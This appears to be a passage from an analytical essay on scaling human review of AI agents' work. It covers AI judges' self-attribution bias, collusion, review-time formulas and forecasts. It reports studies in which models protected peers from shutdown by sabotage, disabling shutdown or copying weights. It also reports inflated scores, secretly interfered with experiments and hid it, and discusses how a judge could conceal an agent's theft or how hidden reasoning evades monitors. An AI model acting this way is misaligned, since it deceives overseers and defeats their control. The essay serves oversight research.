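The drop is larger than it looks. If the ratings of working and failed repairs followed bell curves of equal width, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would catch about 89% of failed repairs when rating them in a new conversation, but only 37% when rating them in the same response.

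Riskier actions produced similar results. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it judged its own work in the same conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

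Letting the models reason more made no consistent difference. Telling them who had written a patch also made little difference, and average ratings stayed within about half a point. Anthropic told the models in its self-preference test that they were grading their own output, so the reassuring result for Opus is weak evidence about self-attribution bias.

The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when models judged other models' work. A team that validates its judge on another model's repairs could therefore measure 0.99 and get 0.89 in use. The team needs to validate the judge on work the judge model itself has just produced, in the format the team will use.

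The remedy is to copy the trajectory into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This takes no human time but uses more computing power because the model has to process the text again. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and models no newer than GPT-5, so the size of the bias in long trajectories is unknown.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested acted to protect another model from being shut down. The researchers only told the models about past interactions with the other model and never asked them to protect it. Some models introduced errors into their answers, some disabled the shutdown process, and some tried to copy the other model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another server. The behaviour was stronger towards models that had cooperated before, and rates reached 99% in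 some conditions.

Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists score inflation among these behaviours, the one closest to what a colluding judge would do. The motive is unclear. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that models might be imitating how people protect each other, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found that some models in simulations mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so we can't infer from their rates how often this would happen elsewhere.

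Models also differ in how often they act secretly. In another scenario from the same work, an agent had objected to an experiment that its team was about to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs combined, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that the scenario might be a test.

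In one run, Gemini reported success without mentioning its interference, then disclosed it when the project lead asked whether the experiment had used the approved settings. A team could similarly ask its judge whether it left out anything it found. Asking takes almost no effort, but one case is weak evidence that it would work on a judge.

A more systematic test is to show the judge the same faulty runs twice, once with a note that the agent will be retired if it fails and once without. If the judge flags 80 of 100 runs without the note and 60 with it, the consequences for the agent are affecting the judge's verdicts. In normal use, the team can avoid telling the judge about the agent's future or its past work with the judge.

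### Recall and the runs that matter most

Validation relies on a judge treating labelled runs like all other runs. This holds for a judge with a shared blind spot. If it treats disabling checks as normal, it will miss disabled checks in the test set too, which will lower its measured recall. But a colluding judge could flag every ordinary fault and withhold only the reports that would have serious consequences for the agent.

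Suppose an agent produces 1,000 faulty runs in a year, and in one of them it copies a password so that it can later work unobserved. A judge that catches 800 of the other 999 faults but conceals the password theft has a recall of 80.0%, compared with 80.1% if it had reported the theft. A random sample of 100 faulty runs has a 90% chance of leaving out the password run, so even a perfect score on that sample probably wouldn't show whether the judge would report the theft.

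The team can plant more such cases, but the judge might recognise them as tests and report them honestly. Extra labels don't solve this problem, because a confidence interval accounts only for sampling error and doesn't cover the possibility that the judge behaves differently when it suspects a test.

People can avoid the problem by reading randomly chosen runs, since the judge then has no influence over which runs they read or what they conclude. But if one run in 10,000 contains serious sabotage, they would need to read about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a case. At half an hour each, that would take about 15,000 hours.

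### Why collusion may be rare

To collude successfully, a judge needs a reason to protect the agent, a way to recognise when to do it, and enough consistency to avoid exposing it. There is no well-known case of a judge knowingly shielding an agent in ordinary use. This is somewhat reassuring, although a successful case would look like an ordinary verdict that the agent did nothing wrong.

Anthropic's February report argues that copies of Claude would find it difficult to coordinate, because they would have to pass plans to each other through code, messages and other plain text that employees or monitors might read. An early attempt might also fail conspicuously. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* objects that a signal that triggers misbehaviour in an agent might also trigger it in the monitor. This objection is especially relevant to judges, because they have to read what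 the agent wrote, and that text can contain the signal.

The need for consistency is a stronger argument when the agent must misbehave many times. If a judge has an independent 95% chance of concealing each of 100 harmful actions, the chance that it conceals all of them is less than 1%. But if the agent needs only one harmful action, the judge has a 95% chance of concealing it. Copies of the same model may also make the same decision in similar cases. Their choices then wouldn't be independent, and the 1% figure would be too low.

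A suspicious pattern of lenient verdicts doesn't prove that a judge meant to hide something. Khullar and colleagues note that self-attribution bias can look like collusion in models that almost certainly aren't scheming. A team that finds such a pattern should first repeat the review in a new conversation. If the leniency disappears, self-attribution bias is the likelier explanation.

### Claude's role in evaluating Claude

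Developers rely heavily on their own models to evaluate new ones. Anthropic used Claude models to grade, score and monitor Opus 4.6 during its training and evaluation. When Anthropic searched for break-ins by its models, Claude also reviewed the flagged transcripts. OpenAI's code reviewer runs on the same model as the coding agent it reviews.

Anthropic judged it unlikely that Claude had hidden evidence about Opus 4.6. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in the most important settings. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by text search or by other methods that didn't use a model's scores. They didn't find many important faults that the scoring models had missed, and saw no sign of deliberate tampering.

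This was a real check, but a small one given how much the models had graded. If the researchers spent 20 of those hours on randomly chosen transcripts, at half an hour each, they read 40. Even if they found no missed faults in those 40, they could rule out only a missed-fault rate above about 7%. They read just a handful of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can complete a harmful side task without attracting attention.

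Anthropic also ran small tests in which Opus 4.6 acted as a monitor and might have been inclined to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning. However, Opus 4.5 did most of the grading, so the tests relied largely on one Claude model to judge whether another would protect a copy of itself. METR's reviewers expected models to recognise such scenarios as artificial, and thought the results provided little evidence unless Anthropic also investigated how that recognition affected behaviour.

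Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude raised the concern, which Mowshowitz shares, that a developer who knows how it will measure alignment may shape its models to do well on those measures. Claude can evidently criticise its developer's methods, but that doesn't show that it would report another Claude model.

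### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for them. In March 2026, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

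In METR's October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An assurance that depends on limited capabilities weakens as models improve. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic acknowledges a similar dependence, in that many of its other claims would fail if its models turned out to have strong covert capabilities.

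METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Outside reviewers depend on what the developer lets them see and publish. For the October review, METR used only the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Any of the four developers covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were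 neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that its need for good working relationships affected some decisions.

Outside review can still expose mistakes that internal review missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff preparing transcripts for METR in August found the set that the first search for break-ins had overlooked.

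### What the remedies cost

The table compares several safeguards in the example of 10,000 runs, 100 of them faulty. The older judge's assumed recall is 60% and its assumed false-alarm rate is 4%, instead of the original 80% and 2%. The judges from the two developers have equal error rates, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

| Arrangement | Runs people read | Hours | Faulty runs found | Multiplier |
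|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 278 | 139 | 80 | 29 |
| Older judge instead | 456 | 228 | 60 | 13 |
| Another developer's judge instead | 278 | 139 | 80 | 29 |
| Both developers' judges, with people reading every flag | 480 | 240 | 88 | 18 |
| Original judge, plus blind reading of 122 passed runs | 400 | 200 | 80 | 20 |

An older or weaker judge may be less able to carry out a subtle deception, but it also misses more of the ordinary faults, as GPT-5 mini did in Li's tests on code repairs. An older model from the same developer isn't fully independent either. Opus 4.6, for example, learned partly from transcripts of earlier models early in its training.

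Switching to an equally good judge from another developer takes little human time if the team already has labelled runs for validating it. This should reduce self-preference and make coordination harder. It may not help if models tend to protect other models in general, and a developer may be unwilling to send its internal trajectories to a competitor. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify the runs of all their models, so most had an outside judge, but GPT-5.5 classified its own runs.

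METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews and have people verify the results. Using both judges on every run would exceed the 200-hour budget, so a team could use both only for its most sensitive work.

Blind human reading of passed runs reduces the multiplier from 29 to 20 but doesn't depend on any model's honesty. Outside reviewers can also do this reading if they have access to the trajectories, but their hours still count as human review time, even if another organisation pays for them. Reviewing only the developer's written report takes much less time, but it can't reveal a fault that the judge hid from the developer.

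Random reading is unlikely to uncover rare collusion, so it makes sense to spend some of these hours on runs where a model would have most reason to protect another, such as those in which the agent could change its monitoring, influence its successor's training or prevent its own shutdown. If 100 of the 10,000 runs are like this, people could read all of them in 50 hours, whatever the judge's verdict, and still have time to read every flagged run.

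## Calculating how far assistance moves the crossover date

The monitor in the 10,000-run example flags 278 runs a month, which take people 139 of their 200 hours to read. If the company's agents completed 20,000 runs a month, the same monitor would flag 556, and reading them would take 278 hours. Review that fits the budget now can exceed it within months, depending on how fast the number of runs grows and how much assistance helps.

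### A formula for the delay

The model below doesn't come from a published source, and nobody has tested it against data. In it, the length of agents' tasks doubles every d_h months, the number of runs doubles every d_N months, and review time per run is proportional to task length raised to the power β. If β is 1, a task twice as long takes twice as long to review. If β is 0.5, it takes about 1.4 times as long, and if β is 0, length makes no difference.

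Each month, review time per run grows by a factor of 2^(β/d_h) and the number of runs by a factor of 2^(1/d_N). Multiplying these gives the growth in total hours, which therefore double every D months, where

1/D = β/d_h + 1/d_N

If task length doubles every four months, the number of runs doubles every six months, and β is 1, then 1/D = 1/4 + 1/6, so D is 2.4 months.

Suppose unaided review takes H hours a month at the start, the budget is B hours and the multiplier is m. After t months, assisted review takes H × 2^(t/D) / m hours. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the crossover:

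t = D × log₂(B/H) + D × log₂(m)

Here log₂ counts doublings, so log₂(8) is 3. The first term is the time until the crossover without assistance. Assistance therefore delays the crossover by D × log₂(m).

| Multiplier | Delay if D is 7 months | Delay if D is 4 months | Delay if D is 2.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 3 months | 1.7 months | 1 month |
| 2 | 7 months | 4 months | 2.4 months |
| 5 | 16 months | 9 months | 6 months |
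| 20 | 30 months | 17 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 47 months | 27 months | 16 months |

Each doubling of the multiplier delays the crossover date by D months, the time the work takes to double, so going from 10 to 20 adds no more time than going from 1 to 2. The growth rate of the work matters just as much as the multiplier: a multiplier of 5 delays the crossover longer when D is 7 months than a multiplier of 20 does when D is 2.4 months.

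Hiring more reviewers also lengthens D. If the review budget doubles every d_B months, the right-hand side of the formula for D falls by 1/d_B. A company that doubled its reviewers every year would lengthen D from 2.4 months to 3.

The model assumes that people give agents longer tasks as soon as agents can handle them. In practice, people will keep delegating many short tasks, so the average task length will probably grow more slowly than the time horizon.

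### One company and four kinds of review

Suppose that at the start of January 2027 a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a month, and a person takes 30 minutes to review each one. The company has 1,000 hours of review time a month, or about six full-time reviewers. Task length doubles every four months, the number of runs doubles every six months, and β is 1.

| Job | Unaided hours needed in January | Hours double every | Crossover without help | Multiplier | Crossover with help |
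|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject every run | 500 | 2.4 months | Mid-March 2027 | 1.35 | Mid-April 2027 |
| Find 80% of the faulty runs | 400 | 2.4 months | Early April 2027 | 20 | Mid-February 2028 |
| Estimate the failure rate from 400 labels a month | 200 | 4 months | Early October 2027 | 3.1 | Late April 2028 |
| Show that under 1% of runs are faulty, with 299 clean reads a month | 150 | 4 months | End of November 2027 | 1.35 | Late January 2028 |

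The last two jobs grow more slowly because the number of labels needed for a given margin of error hardly depends on the number of runs. Their hours increase only because each run gets longer. This slower growth affects the crossover date more than the multiplier does. The company could keep estimating its failure rate without assistance for almost six months after it could no longer approve every run with assistance.

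The multiplier of 1.35 comes from the time law students saved on debt cases in Los Angeles, and it may not carry over to agents' work. The other two multipliers come from calculations about a hypothetical monitor. If the company could reach a multiplier of 5 for approving runs, the maximum in the example where 6 of 30 minutes were unavoidable, its human evaluation time would last until the end of August.

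A monitor delays the crossover date by ten months, but nobody finds the faulty runs it misses. If its recall stays at 80% and the failure rate is constant, the number of missed faulty runs doubles every six months, along with the total number of runs.

### How fast tasks are getting longer

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in early 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that time horizons on METR's software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. Recent growth has been faster. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that two forecasters at the AI Futures Project had cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, partly because newly tested models had continued the fast trend.

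The newest measurements are the least certain. Cotra gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Taken literally, that is a doubling in two months, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the bottom of that range would mean almost no growth. In January, Cotra expected 24 hours by the end of 2026, and weeks later the guess was over 100. Both forecasts exceed 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR thought its tasks could measure reliably in May. METR has since added longer tasks, but the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

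Figures on real work suggest a similar pace. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. I fitted the kind of curve METR uses to these shares, using the middle of each range as the task length. On that fit, the task length at which agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. However, each curve has only two points. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the gain may come from choosing tasks better.

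Growth could speed up further if AI accelerates AI research. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past on tasks with clear goals. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If the growth of time horizons had sped up by the same factor, a seven-month doubling time would have shrunk to 3.7 months. That is close to the recent doubling time of four months, which may therefore already reflect at least part of this acceleration.

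### How fast people are using more agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares agents' running time with the working time of the company's research staff. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI reports an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day in October. If the two figures are comparable, running time doubled about every 2.3 months.

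Running time rises with the length of each run as well as the number of runs. If the length of a run grows in proportion to task length, then 2.3 months is an estimate of D with β at 1, which is very close to the 2.4 months in the example. With task length doubling every four months, the number of runs would double a little faster than every six months.

But OpenAI is an unusual employer because its researchers have access to the company's own agents, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October. Most organisations are probably adding agents more slowly, which would give them a longer D and more time.

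One month of ordinary use can produce more agent transcripts than the users could read in a month. METR collected 5,305 coding-agent transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. At 30 minutes each, reading them would take about 2,650 hours, more than twice what seven people work in a month. The staff directed the agents as they worked, so nobody had to read all the transcripts afterwards. But an agent that works alone overnight produces the same kind of transcript with nobody watching.

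Science shows signs of a similar strain. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. The scientists also said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. That would give them more results to check.

### How review time grows with task length

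Nobody seems to have measured β for agent trajectories, and the answer depends heavily on β. The table varies it and keeps the other assumptions from the example.

| β | D | Delay from a multiplier of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 3.4 months | 8 months |
| 1 | 2.4 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 1.8 months | 4 months |

The available evidence suggests that β is above zero but doesn't show how far above. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT. Scientists followed up on about a third of requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. However, the analysis counted follow-ups rather than minutes, and the expertise a task requires isn't the same as its length. OpenAI found that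 agents needed more human steering as tasks became more complex. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

Cotra's post gives a reason to expect β to settle near 1 for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, but a month-long software project divides fairly well, and a years-long project almost has to be divided. If a 160-hour project consists of 20 eight-hour pieces, a reviewer can check each piece separately, and review time grows in proportion to the project's length. But the reviewer must also check that the pieces fit together. Twenty pieces have 190 possible pairings, so if many of them interact, β will be above 1.

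A team can estimate its own β from a few weeks of records. If reviewing one-hour tasks takes 10 minutes on average and reviewing eight-hour tasks takes 40, an eightfold increase in length has produced a fourfold increase in review time, so β is 2/3. The comparison is fair only if the escape rate is the same for both, because skimming the long runs makes β look lower than it is.

The team also needs to know how long each task would have taken a person, which a language model can estimate from the transcript. METR tested this on 34 transcripts and found that the model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of people's estimates. Errors that large tend to make the estimate of β too low, so the tasks should cover a wide range of lengths.

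Two other inputs are missing from the published evidence. Companies rarely disclose how many hours they have for review, and no series of measurements shows how the multiplier has changed over time at a fixed escape rate. This may be why nobody appears to have published a crossover date, for one company or for agents' work in general.

### When the multiplier grows too

So far the multiplier has been constant. If it doubles every d_m months, the hours that people need after assistance double every D′ months, where

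1/D′ = 1/D − 1/d_m

If D is 2.4 months and the multiplier doubles every four months, D′ is six months. The company that has to approve every run, starting from a multiplier of 1.35, would then reach the crossover in mid-September instead of mid-April. If the multiplier doubles every 2.4 months, the hours stop growing and the company never reaches the crossover.

Keeping up at that rate would require the multiplier to grow 32-fold in a year. It would have to grow eightfold with a D of four months, and about 3.3-fold with a D of seven months. The measured multipliers are far smaller when people look at every case, ranging from about 1.05 for the web-agent display to about 1.8 for mammography.

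Work that only people can do would eventually stop the growth in any case. With the ceiling of 5 mentioned above and a D of 2.4 months, assistance can't delay the crossover by more than six months.

This limit is looser if the unavoidable human time doesn't grow with the task. Suppose each run needs 6 minutes of human time to understand the request and make the decision, however long the task is. With a perfect assistant for everything else, the company would need 100 hours in January 2027, and that figure would double every six months along with the number of runs. The company could approve every run until late August 2028. It therefore makes sense for a company to design its agents' work so that the final decision stays short, for instance by having people agree in advance on what a repair must achieve.

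A monitor can exceed that ceiling, but people still have to deal with the real faults. If 1% of runs are faulty, even a perfect monitor can't have a multiplier above 100. At a D of 2.4 months, a multiplier of 100 delays the crossover by 16 months. If agents improved and their failure rate halved every six months, the number of faulty runs in the example would stay constant, and only their increasing length would add to the hours.

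### Better judges, checks and proofs

The multiplier could grow as judges improve. In Li's tests on code repairs, GPT-6 Sol caught about 1.8 times as many of a typical agent's failures as the weaker GPT-5 mini. If both flagged the same share of runs, GPT-6 Sol's multiplier for finding faults would also be about 1.8 times as high. But the judges tended to do worse on more capable agents, so some of the improvement in judges will only offset the improvement in agents.

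Agents already seem better at some kinds of checking than at complex coding. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve checking training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that serves models. The two kinds of task differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Some of the assistant's work would also need to be checked if it failed at a fifth of its checks.

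Agents can also write tests and proofs that replace human reading, which could matter more than faster reading because it lowers β. For example, an agent could write a program that compares every invoice with its order. After an engineer read this program once, it would check every later repair to the billing system, however long the repair took. With the other assumptions unchanged, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises D from 2.4 to 3.4 months, so every multiplier adds over 40% more time. The agent that repairs the billing system must not be able to edit the program, or it could turn off this check too.

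Mathematics is probably where this works best. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. When a proof is written in a formal language, a computer checks every step and catches such errors. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but this takes little longer for a million-line proof than for a hundred-line one.

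Much of the work agents do has no such test. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Newsroom America adds that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that assistance will improve fastest where a computer can verify the result, and more slowly where reviewers must judge whether a research question was worth asking or an analysis was convincing. Those judgments may come to take up most of the review budget.

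### Errors in common and unreadable reasoning

The multiplier could shrink as models improve. More capable models tend to make more similar errors, so a better judge may still overlook a better agent's mistakes.

Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests of this ability in mathematics, without written working GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take up to about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, and mathematics problems differ from agents' usual work. Still, an agent with this ability could make a fairly complicated decision and leave no explanation of it in the trajectory.

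In the billing run, the agent might once have written that the check was getting in the way and that it would turn the check off. Either a judge or a person would notice that sentence. If the agent writes nothing, the trajectory still contains the command that disables the check, but the reader has to work out whether disabling it was reasonable. It may be impossible to tell whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

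Both people and the judge lose the written reasoning, so unaided review may also take longer. The multiplier falls only if the loss hurts the judge more than it hurts people, but the hours needed will rise either way. Faults that show up in the result, such as invoices that don't match orders, will be no harder to find.

In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues wrote in *Loss of Oversight* that they expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless somebody intervened, drawing on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government and elsewhere. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent were weakening, some of them faster than expected. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), notes that a monitor typically reads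 both an agent's actions and its reasoning. A team that relies heavily on the reasoning should measure its judge's recall with the reasoning removed, to learn how much it would lose.

### The economics of verification

Some economists think human review will fall behind regardless. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result can't fall nearly as fast because it is bounded by human time and experience. Over time, agents can therefore do more and more work that people can't afford to check.

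Catalini and colleagues point out that AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds. Longer tasks with higher stakes can't be verified that quickly. Many will end up in what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

Their argument also implies that a company has little reason to stop its agents when its reviewers run out of time, because it gets the benefit of unverified work immediately while other people bear much of the risk. In the example, the company that approves every run would need about 2,100 hours of review a month by July 2027, even with a multiplier of 1.35. If it stuck to its 1,000 hours and still approved or rejected everything, reviewers would spend less than half the necessary time on each run. The escape rate would rise, but only an independent audit would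 reveal it because there would be no backlog.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so if agents take it over, fewer people will learn enough to check it. Experts also help AI replace them when they turn what they know into training data. Both effects seem plausible to me, but they would take years to reduce the review budget noticeably, whereas the hours needed might double every few months.

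Catalini and colleagues are especially sceptical of using AI to verify AI, which they think produces false confidence because the models share blind spots. The evidence on correlated errors supports this concern. But assistance can still help. Assisted readers in the Los Angeles court study were both faster and more accurate. People have a limited number of hours for review, but the amount they can review in an hour can still rise. Catalini and colleagues don't think failure is inevitable. They call for heavy investment in tools that make agents' work easier to observe, in training people to verify it, and in liability rules that make companies pay for the damage their agents do.

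People who expect assistance to keep pace usually argue that the systems that do the work can also check it. OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher could work on safety, and that more capable systems could help build protections against dangerous agents. The argument is reasonable, because each new model is available as a judge about as soon as it is available as an agent. But the multiplier may still grow too slowly, and OpenAI warns that safety work may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

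Which side is right probably depends on the kind of review. Catalini and colleagues' argument is strongest where a person has to approve each piece of work and no test can determine whether it is good. It is weakest for proofs and well-specified software, which machines can mostly check, and for estimating failure rates, where the number of labels needed barely depends on how much work the agents do.

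### How much time the multiplier has to cover

A team that is exactly at its limit in January 2027 can use the formula to calculate the multiplier it needs to stay within budget until a given date.

| Within budget until | D of 7 months | D of 4 months | D of 2.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| January 2028 | 3.3 | 8 | 32 |
| July 2028 | 5.9 | 23 | 181 |

These dates matter because some forecasters expect AI to take over research soon. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

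Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher. They adjusted one model to fit METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, and its median is February 2027. A simpler version gives July or September, and other extrapolations run from late 2027 to mid-2028. These dates are uncertain, since less than three months earlier the most bullish forecaster gave only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on a single company.

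If they are right, a team at its limit has roughly six to eighteen months in which people would still be reviewing work that other people could have done. At a D of four months, the team would need a multiplier of about 3 to cover six months and about 23 to cover eighteen. A multiplier of 3 may be achievable for finding faults, but no one has measured one that high for approving work piece by piece.

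After that, the formula becomes doubtful. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about whether time horizons will start to grow faster than exponentially, and that it isn't clear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding. Faster-than-exponential growth would shorten D over time, so each multiplier would delay the crossover by less than the first table indicates. If D started at 2.4 months and each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a multiplier of 20 would delay the crossover by about 9 months instead of 10, and no constant multiplier could delay it by more than 24 months.
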